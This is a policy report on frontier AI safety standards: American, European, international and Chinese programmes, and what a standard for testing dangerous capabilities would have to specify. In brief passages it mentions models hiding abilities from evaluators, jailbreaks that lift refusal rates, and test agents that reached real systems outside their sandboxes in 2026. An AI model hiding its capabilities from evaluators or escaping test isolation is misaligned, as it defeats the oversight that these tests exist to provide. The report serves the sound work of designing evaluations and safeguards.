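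The word "framework" suggests a process standard. The standard could still be demanding if, for example, it required developers to set capability thresholds before training and to get an outside review before changing them. If it only required them to "consider" thresholds, almost any developer with a written policy could comply.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a visible part in the project. ANSI's announcement includes an endorsement of the standard from the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, and lists him as moderator of a session on it at an ANSI conference in July 2026. The other speakers were to come from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI doesn't say whether the Forum proposed the project or is drafting the text, and the list of speakers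 doesn't show who votes on the committee.

The Frontier Model Forum already works on the same subject. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* aims to refine the idea of such frameworks and establish best practices for them. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to NIST's planned testing standard, the Forum calls itself "industry-supported" and says it draws on the expertise of its member firms. At least some of this material will probably reach the INCITS committee.

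The project has reached the third of the six stages of coverage, approval as a project. No draft text appears to be public, and the announcement gives no timetable. ANSI lists the project number as "594202x", where "202x" is the usual American placeholder for an undecided publication year.

### Are developers writing their own rules?

Frontier developers have an interest in a standard that matches what they already do. They also have most of the relevant knowledge, since few outsiders have trained a frontier model or tested one without its safeguards. If these companies supply most of the experts and the first draft, other members may spend their time editing that draft instead of asking whether it is strict enough.

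ANSI's procedural rules, the *Essential Requirements*, give outsiders some protection by barring any single interest group from dominating the process. The usual test of balance is that no interest category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the votes on a safety-related standard, or a majority on any other standard. It isn't obvious which limit would apply to a framework for managing frontier AI risks.

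The choice between the two limits could decide a close vote. ANSI's usual test of consensus requires two-thirds of the votes cast to be in favour, so if all 30 members of a committee vote, a standard needs 20 votes. Under the stricter limit, developers could hold at most 10 seats, and the other 20 members could pass a standard that every developer opposed. Under the looser limit, developers could hold 15 seats, which would let them block any text and pass their own with only five allies.

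Even a balanced committee may be less independent than it appears. A software company that builds its products on a frontier model may count as a user, although it depends on the developer and may not want stricter rules that raise its costs. Civil society groups have an equal right to take part but may struggle to pay an expert to attend meetings for several years.

People outside the committee can also object. Before ANSI approves an American National Standard, it announces the draft for public comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The committee must consider each objection and explain its response in writing. It must show any unresolved objections to the voting members, who may then change their votes. For example, a biosecurity researcher could point out that the draft has no test for help with toxins. The committee could reject her argument, but only if it gave its reasons and still had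 enough votes to approve the draft.

She could then appeal, first within INCITS and later to ANSI. These appeals concern procedure, for example whether the committee excluded someone or failed to answer a comment. ANSI would not rule on whether the standard makes a biological attack less likely. The safeguards are therefore better at preventing a closed process than a weak standard, and much depends on who joins the committee while the text can still be changed. NIST's CAISI has tested frontier models without relying on developers' reports, so NIST could be an especially useful member if CAISI staff are allowed to share what they found.

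## European, international and other national standards programmes

The INCITS committee behind the American frontier risk framework also prepares US positions for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. A document that begins in one country can become an international standard through SC 42, and other countries can then adopt it. The European Union relies mainly on its own committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards to support the AI Act. JTC 21's programme covers high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models. SC 42 has begun preliminary work on a safety standard that might cover frontier models.

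### How countries work through SC 42

A country takes part in SC 42 through a mirror committee, a national group that follows the international projects, decides how the country votes and nominates experts. China's is SAC/SC42, and Britain's is ART/1 at the British Standards Institution (BSI), which also consults people outside the committee. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, for example, invited comments on a planned SC 42 guide to AI in safety functions, such as a machine's emergency stop.

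National bodies can also propose projects, as China's SAC did in April 2024 with its *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024), and so can SC 42 itself. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024), the subcommittee asked its members to approve a project to develop guidance on the risks of generative AI. China's market regulator links this project to deepfakes and model poisoning. The ballot ran for about 12 weeks and closed on 22 January 2025. By July the project had been approved and was under Chinese leadership, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

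Countries can adopt an SC 42 standard by issuing its text as a national standard. China's SAC/SC42 has adopted two, one on AI terminology and one on AI management systems, but neither provides a test for frontier risk.

SAC/SC42 also wants to contribute more Chinese standards internationally, including frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence. Its current projects include a guidance document on evaluating the alignment of large language models. This document could be relevant to loss of control or could mainly concern whether a model's answers follow content rules.

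CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a presentation by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, gives a rough picture of who has influence in SC 42:

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standards led | 8 | 31 | 9 |
| Registered experts | Over 400 | Over 300 | Over 100 |
| Main posts | Chair and committee manager | Heads of the groups on trustworthiness and on natural language processing | Head of the group on computational methods |

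CESI counts 81 international standards, apparently including unfinished ones. Europe has the lead even though most frontier developers are American or Chinese. This is partly because EU countries take part separately and each has a vote, though the EU itself is not a member.

SC 42's five main working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods. Joint groups with other committees deal with subjects such as testing, health, functional safety and finance. None of these groups deals specifically with frontier risk, so a project on it would have to be assigned to one of them or to a new group.

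### What the Commission asked JTC 21 to write

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as "European Counsellors" to check that draft standards match the law, but they don't write the drafts.

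In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request. It covers the same ten subjects and applies only to high-risk AI systems.

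The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, along with AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A frontier model can be part of a high-risk system, but its capability alone doesn't make it one.

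Of the ten standards, the one on human oversight probably comes closest to addressing loss of control. It supports Article 14 of the AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. The cybersecurity standard covers the protection of high-risk systems from attack but not the use of those systems to carry out attacks.

The focus on high-risk systems stems from the AI Act's history. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. This chapter regulates models by their capabilities. The Commission made its first standardisation request before the Act was final. It kept the original scope when it replaced the request in June 2025, although the duties for models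 with systemic risk were already law and due to take effect within weeks.

The AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for the duties on general-purpose models "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), which seems to leave the timing to the Commission. In July 2025 CESI expected a request that year, but in May 2026 the Commission's FAQ still listed only the ten high-risk subjects and referred to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. There is no sign that the Commission has requested a standard on models with systemic risk. Such a standard has not clearly reached the second stage on the six-stage scale of coverage, which is a listing in a plan.

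### How late the standards are

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly behind schedule. The June 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later, which they also missed.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure. It lets JTC 21 publish a draft without the final vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage, and leave their comments for the next edition. If a national body approves the risk management draft but comments that it overlooks an important kind of misuse, the standard could take effect without that gap being fixed.

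A smaller group was also to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Another complaint was about openness, which Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up with the Commission in November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but that does not let outsiders follow the arguments while a text can still change.

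EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to appear. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, with legal effect from 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard supports only Article 17 of the AI Act. A provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for its model's accuracy or robustness.

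*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if JTC 21 is late again.

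For frontier models, by contrast, the EU let the duties begin without a standard and is using the Code of Practice until one is ready. This suggests that regulators need not wait for a standard if they have another detailed account of what developers should do. Having the Code also makes a request for frontier standards less urgent.

The Commission proposed in October 2026 to speed up European standardisation generally. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the changes would reduce the average time for a standard from six years to four. Four years is still slow for frontier AI, since work on a standard finished when the proposal was made would have begun before ChatGPT was released. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, which could matter more than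 the shorter timeline. Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

### Does catastrophic risk fit a product safety standard?

The requested standard on risk management is the best test of whether JTC 21's methods could work for catastrophic risk. Providers must manage risk throughout a system's life. The European Commission's request defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, while ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A company using the ISO definition could treat a lawsuit as the main risk of an AI system that injures people, whereas the European definition requires it to assess the injuries themselves.

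Some catastrophic risks fit this approach well. Suppose a company sells an AI system that balances supply and demand on a national power grid. The system's purpose is clear, and engineers can list the ways it might fail. They can also run it on a simulated grid, feed it false sensor readings and count how often it causes a blackout.

The standards are much less suited to the risk that a general chatbot helps a terrorist grow a pathogen. The Commission wants them to address risks that arise from high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose". A general chatbot has no single purpose, and it isn't a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for high-risk systems. A company that built a recruitment tool on the same model would have to consider how recruiters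 might misuse the tool, but the standard would not require anyone to consider how a terrorist might misuse the chatbot.

Standards under the AI Act could address only some loss-of-control risks. If an agent runs part of a water utility, the standards on human oversight and risk management could require a way to stop it and evidence that this works. But the standards would not apply to an agent that escaped from a developer's laboratory during training, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market.

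A provider that calculated risk by multiplying probability by severity would treat a 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as equal, because both come to 0.01 expected deaths. The Commission's definition doesn't require multiplication, so JTC 21 could set stricter rules for the most severe outcomes. It would be harder to justify a probability such as 1 in 1,000,000. Carmakers can estimate the risk of a brake failure from years of accident records, but nobody has such records for pandemics caused with the help of AI.

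The Commission's instruction to follow the state of the art would also give JTC 21 a reason to leave out some of the most relevant tests. By state of the art, the Commission means accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research, so methods for detecting whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators may not qualify. However, the Commission also wants objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, which would rule out countermeasures as vague as some of TC260's.

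JTC 21 could still add a clause on weapons to the standard, but following it would bring no presumption of conformity. Every harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they support, and a clause on chatbots that help terrorists would match none of the requirements for high-risk systems. A separate request under Article 55, which already covers models and systemic risks, would solve this. The product safety approach therefore seems usable for frontier risk, but not under the current request.

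### SC 42's preliminary work on AI safety

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 doesn't have to follow the EU's legal categories. Its official scope is standardisation in the area of artificial intelligence, according to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024). It has a new preliminary work item on "Safety of AI models, systems and applications", according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the announcement of a podcast recorded in May.

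Gealy, who leads the item, is in charge of standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. He previously spent fifteen years testing and operating spacecraft. SaferAI has studied misuse, specifically how frontier models such as Claude Mythos could make cyberattacks worse.

The word "models" in the title is promising, because a standard for models could apply before anyone has built a product or chosen a use. It is unclear from the title whether the work will cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, because "safety" could equally refer to faults in ordinary applications, such as a warehouse robot that fails to notice a worker.

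The project is a preliminary work item, which puts it at the second of the six stages of coverage, and SC 42 has not yet agreed to write a standard. SC 42 had 48 participating members in July 2025. If they all voted, a formal proposal would need 32 votes in favour to pass.

Gealy also co-edits the European risk management standard and edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming language models. This should help keep the three documents consistent. It may also be a sign that few people know both frontier safety and standards work. If so, progress could depend heavily on how much time they have.

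A finished SC 42 standard would not automatically gain legal effect in Europe. CEN can adopt ISO standards, but the Commission wants harmonised standards to use them only where they are compatible with the AI Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management because its goals and definitions differed from the Act's, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286. The Commission could object to an international safety standard on the same grounds, particularly if it defined risk differently from the Act.

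### Countries outside the three large programmes

The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India all take part in SC 42. They could therefore adopt a frontier safety standard from SC 42 into their national catalogues, even if no committee at home had planned one. This would help countries with few experts, although they would have to accept compromises made by others or work out changes themselves.

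The UK also adopts European standards because BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. BSI announced the British edition of EN 18286 on 23 July 2026, 11 days after the European bodies adopted the original. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertises the presumption of conformity, but companies gained this only in October, after the Commission published the reference to the standard. British companies can use the standard to sell into the EU, but adopting it doesn't make the AI Act apply in the UK.

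Some countries also work through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). CESI counts 100 standards from one ITU group on AI in multimedia, of which China led 96, South Korea three and Brazil one. The group also covers subjects outside multimedia, including how to evaluate agents built on large models. China has had far more success there than in SC 42, but the group's standards may carry less weight elsewhere because so few countries led them.

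### Three groups of countries that could write frontier standards

In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed that government AI safety institutes contribute more to international standards. The institutes have technical staff, and some test models. As public bodies, they could also represent interests other than those of developers. The paper compares three groups of countries by how quickly they could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept the results and how much expertise they have.

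| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42's full membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

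The paper lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI from a summit in May 2024. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. These governments have broadly similar values, so they might agree fairly quickly on how much risk to accept from a model and revise the limit as models improved. But China could reject a limit it had no part in setting. Most of the institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

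A US–China group would include the two leading AI powers and might reduce the pressure on each to cut corners. Its members would probably meet in private, without companies, civil society or most other countries. According to the paper, American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies is likely to be the main obstacle. China might also be reluctant to join a group made up mostly of countries closer to the United States, in which case the two could work together without other countries.

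SC 42 has an established procedure and the widest membership, which includes Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. But it is slow, and most of its members are general standards organisations that rely on advice from people in their own countries. If that advice comes mainly from AI companies, the companies' views may dominate. Under the proposal, safety institutes would become the main advisers on AI.

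The low score for SC 42's expertise is questionable because it rates the national organisations, while individual specialists write the drafts. The United States alone has registered more than 400 of these specialists. Interpretability is also an odd topic to assign to SC 42. NIST considers the subject in need of basic research, so it would seem to require the most expert group rather than the one rated least expert.

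The three groups could work in sequence. For example, the Seoul signatories could agree on a test of whether a model helps with nerve agents, along with a limit on the result, and then submit both to SC 42. This would save drafting time, but countries that had no say in the limit could vote against it or try to weaken it, so some of the time saved might be lost.

Political conditions have changed since 2024. The paper expressed hope that preparations for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris would bring support for US–China work. According to CESI, the summit instead shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its declaration. The American institute has a new name and has reportedly stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder for other countries to build standards on its tests.

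SC 42 has started on part of the work that the paper assigned to the United States and China. Its ISO project, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, would give countries a common format for incident reports. It would not include the guidance for developers that a response plan would need, such as how to contain an escaped agent.

The US and Chinese governments could discuss such plans in their 2026 AI dialogue. To turn an agreement into a standard, they could take it to SC 42, where both have a vote and neither could pass it alone.

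## What a standard for testing models would have to specify

No standards body appears to have published a test for dangerous capabilities that two laboratories could run on the same frontier model and get comparable results. The closest attempts are a draft international standard on testing generative AI (ISO/IEC 42119-8) and NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks.

### Capability and safeguards

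A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, while a safeguard evaluation measures what it will do for a user who tries to misuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) carries out both. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Training a model to refuse certain requests is one such measure.

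A test of how dangerous a model is needs to measure both its willingness to answer dangerous questions and its ability to answer them correctly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) multiplies the two to get a single score. A strong model that can answer 80% of the questions correctly but agrees to answer only 5% would score 0.04. A weaker model that can answer 20% and agrees to answer 90% would score 0.18, so it is more dangerous as released. But if someone finds a jailbreak that makes the strong model answer 90% of requests, its score rises to 0.72. A regulator who saw only the combined score of 0.04 would have no warning that this could happen.

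The capability score matters even more for models with open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that these models largely lack the safeguards a developer can add when it runs a model on its own servers.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best got 67%. The models also answered most of the questions that they recognised might be dual-use. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this willingness to answer.

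Neither measurement predicts how much harm will occur. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed testing framework, treats dangerous capability as a model's potential to help an attacker along a path to misuse. Actual harm also depends on the attacker's intentions, the surroundings and any filters on the model's output. *FUSE* notes that question banks, refusal tests and scoring guides already exist, but no evaluation has combined them under one protocol.

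### The threat and the tasks

Two laboratories first need to agree on what they are measuring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define this precisely and to state what they have left out. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the EU.

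A standard that only required testing a model's "ability to carry out cyberattacks" would be too vague. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, and assumes that the attacker already has access. Its ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply to small, poorly defended networks. Another laboratory could add defenders and get much lower scores, but still describe its test in the same words.

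Specifying the threat also means specifying the kind of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* identifies three main methods of testing for misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Each method rests on different assumptions about the attacker. An uplift trial with first-year biology students, for instance, would reveal little about how much a model helps a trained virologist.

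Even with an agreed threat, the choice of tasks can change the result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The same model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in only 3 of 10 attempts. A standard would have to specify the tasks, or at least their number, format and difficulty.

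### Model version, tools and computing budget

A model's name alone doesn't identify which version was tested. AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds that confusion between the versions contributed to a public disagreement over whether the model was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people had seen results only for the earlier version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

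The same version of a model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, for example if the company compresses it to save memory. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record the provider as well as the version, and to state whether the safeguards were on or off.

Test results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. AISI warns that outside researchers may release new agent software or find new ways to get around safeguards. A standard would need to specify which of these developments require a new test.

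Computing budgets matter because models often do better when they can work longer. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), NIST's draft on benchmarks gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example limit for an agent. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects models would improve further with more.

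AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allows only 2.5 million tokens and a simple set of tools for its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A standard could require two results, one with a small fixed budget for comparing models and one with a budget closer to what a serious attacker could afford.

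### Effort, scoring and the human baseline

Testers can often improve a model's performance by rewording instructions or changing its settings, a process called capability elicitation. A laboratory that puts little effort into it may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. A standard could set a minimum number of working hours for elicitation, or follow NIST AI 800-1 in comparing the testers' resources with those of a real attacker.

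Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers adjust their instructions to suit the questions they will report on. To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 100 questions, a laboratory might use 3 for early exploration, 75 for improving its instructions and 22 for the final result. It should not look at the final 22 until it has finished making changes.

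The scoring rule can affect a test result as much as the model does. If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding each time it tries a task, its average score is 30%. But if the rule counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the model's expected score is about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. That rule may suit cyberattacks, since a hacker can often try again. It would be less suitable for making a poison if the attacker had only enough ingredients for one attempt.

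An average score also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that one model may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average fails different tasks on each run. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks would still have solved only 30% after ten attempts. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to detect such differences, and they want evaluators to report the variation for each task.

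Safeguard tests need their own unit of measurement, because a refusal rate depends heavily on how skilled and persistent the attacker is. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. FAR.AI found large differences between companies and between types of risk, and it has proposed a minimal standard for safeguards.

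If another AI model grades the answers, the International Network recommends checking a sample of its grades against human judgements. Otherwise, two laboratories could report different scores for identical answers.

Finally, a score is more informative if readers know how people would do on the same tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate. A comparison with people who have only a search engine is more useful for measuring marginal risk, and NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift may help with that.

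### How many runs are enough?

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If laboratories repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true success rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small numbers of runs. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

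(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table applies this formula to AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and to three invented results.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (AISI, earlier version) | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 (AISI, newer version) | 60% | 31–83% |
| 0 of 10 (invented) | 0% | 0–28% |
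| 30 of 100 (invented) | 30% | 22–40% |
| 60 of 100 (invented) | 60% | 50–69% |

Suppose a model fails a standard if it can complete the range more than 40% of the time. The earlier version appears to pass and the newer one appears to fail, but both intervals include 40%, so ten runs aren't enough to tell whether either version passes. They aren't enough to rank the two versions reliably either. If both had a true success rate of 45%, ten runs of each would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI does have other evidence that the newer version is stronger, because that version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

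A limit for catastrophic risk would probably be much lower than 40%, which makes the problem worse. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 28%. To bring the upper end of the interval below 1%, a laboratory would need about 380 runs with no successes. At 100 million tokens per run, that could take 38 billion tokens.

Partial credit can provide more information from each run. AISI also counts completed steps, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 out of 32. A standard could also apply its limit to the upper end of the interval instead of the observed rate. Developers would then have a reason to do more runs, because a small test would leave the upper end too high. Rules for what a developer must do if its model exceeds the limit belong in a risk management standard.

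These intervals cover only chance differences between runs on the same range and don't show how the model would do on other networks. NIST's guidance AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on a wider set of similar questions, and ExecutiveGov reports that the two may need different calculations. A laboratory making claims about company networks in general would need more ranges as well as more runs.

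### Isolation and reporting

In 2026, models under test several times reached real systems outside their test environments, so a standard would also have to set rules for isolation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices that NIST and two US security agencies published that October. The practices include using infrastructure only once, limiting network connections to a strict list, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

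Isolation also protects the result. The International Network warns that models may search for the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. But an agent without internet access may do worse than a real attacker's agent, which could download tools and read manuals. Two laboratories would therefore need to give the model the same access, perhaps by providing copies of the same websites and software inside the isolated network.

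A test report would have to include enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test. The International Network recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings, and keeping full logs of what the model read and wrote. A second laboratory can use the logs to check whether the model lacked an ability, misunderstood the instructions or refused to answer.

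### CAICT's test of coding models

A Chinese test shows how much detail a testing standard would need. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT graded one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

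When CAICT tested requests to write code, non-experts obtained functional attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

Suppose a second laboratory wanted to reproduce the grades. It could download the same models, an advantage over testing closed ones, but it would also need to know the following:

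- **Grading rule:** CAICT tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, as well as for misuse. A model that writes poor code but refuses to write malware might get the same grade as one that writes excellent code of both kinds. The laboratory would need the weight of each test and the boundaries between grades.
- **Non-experts:** They could be real people with no programming experience, or testers writing simple requests. Their time limit and the help available to them would also affect the result.
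- **Functional attack code:** A program might count as functional if it runs without errors, or only if it breaks into a particular system. Antivirus software on that system could change the result.
- **Number of attempts:** Both 18 successes in 55 attempts and 327 in 1,000 come to 32.7%. The Wilson intervals are about 22–46% and 30–36%.
- **What the 9.5% is a share of:** If it is a share of all outputs, nearly a third of the functional attack code was ready to use. If it is a share of the functional attack code, only about 3% of all attempts produced something ready to use.
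- **Prompt attacks:** The laboratory would need the same attacks, since a newer technique might produce a much lower rejection rate.
- **Baseline:** Without knowing how often non-experts succeed using only a search engine, nobody can tell how much of the 32.7% is due to the models.

The grades are still useful for comparing the 15 models if CAICT tested them all in the same way. They are less useful to a foreign regulator who wants to know whether a model CAICT graded "medium" would get the same grade under another laboratory's test.

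### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 as an international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. ISO lists the standard as a Technical Specification and says a working group has prepared a draft. The standard is therefore past the third of the six stages of coverage, approval as a project, but hasn't clearly reached the fourth, which requires a text that outsiders can read.

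The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* covers systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots. Its stated aims are consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results. It includes red-teaming through prompts but excludes attacks such as data poisoning. A separate project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, deals with red-teaming AI systems of all kinds.

Under the proposal, the standard will describe what a good assessment should cover without setting quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes the standard easier to agree on and slower to go out of date. However, a laboratory that used 50 prompts and one that used 50,000 could both comply. A compromise would be to require enough prompts to reach a stated level of precision.

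The restriction to text is a more serious limitation for frontier risk. The standard could cover a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin, but probably not an agent that breaks into a network by running commands, as in AISI's cyber ranges. The proposal mentions false statements, toxic language, bias and misuse in general, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

### What NIST's guidance covers

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is more detailed about measurement. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network built its own July 2026 guide on this draft and added advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation.

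The table compares the ISO/IEC proposal with these two documents.

| Item | ISO/IEC 42119-8 proposal | NIST's draft and the International Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Safety and misuse in general | Evaluators define what they want to measure |
| Tasks | What to cover, without quantities | How to choose a suitable benchmark |
| Model version | Not mentioned | Record version, provider and safeguards |
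| Tools and compute | Not mentioned | Record settings and budgets |
| Elicitation | Red-teaming with prompts | Tune on separate questions and record each change |
| Number of runs | No minimum | Balance cost against uncertainty |
| Scoring | Benchmarks need a predefined target | Check automated graders and explain how scores combine |
| Human baseline | Not mentioned | Useful for some purposes |
| Uncertainty | Methods for interpreting results, without details | Report standard errors or intervals |
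| Isolation | Not mentioned | Isolate the test, mainly to prevent cheating |
| Reporting | Good documentation | Keep logs and qualify claims |

NIST and the International Network address every item in some form, but they leave most of the choices to the evaluator. This suits guidance meant for many purposes, from buying office software to assessing cyber risk. But two laboratories could follow the guidance carefully and still choose different threats, tasks and budgets. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities would have to specify these for a particular risk.

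Both documents also focus on automated benchmarks. The International Network's document excludes red-teaming, human uplift studies and expert assessments, and leaves most questions about agents to other documents, including NIST's draft. NIST plans more guidelines on other types of evaluation.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST project, a four-stage method that lets organisations build customised tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones. A hospital might learn more from a test designed around its own patients, but the results would be hard to compare with anyone else's. Comparison matters more for frontier risks, because a regulator may have to decide whether two companies' models are equally dangerous.

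### Test content that is too dangerous to publish

Anyone can buy a published standard, so a committee can't print detailed questions about making a nerve agent, let alone the correct answers. Publication would also spoil the test, because developers might train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. NIST's draft suggests marking test files with "canary strings", unique sequences that can help reveal whether a model was trained on the file, though they can't undo a leak.

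A committee could instead publish the method and put the hazardous tasks in a restricted annex, available only to approved laboratories. NIST already does something similar for less dangerous subjects. In July 2026 it launched a service that tests models on data their developers can't see, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Scale also keeps DualChem's questions private.

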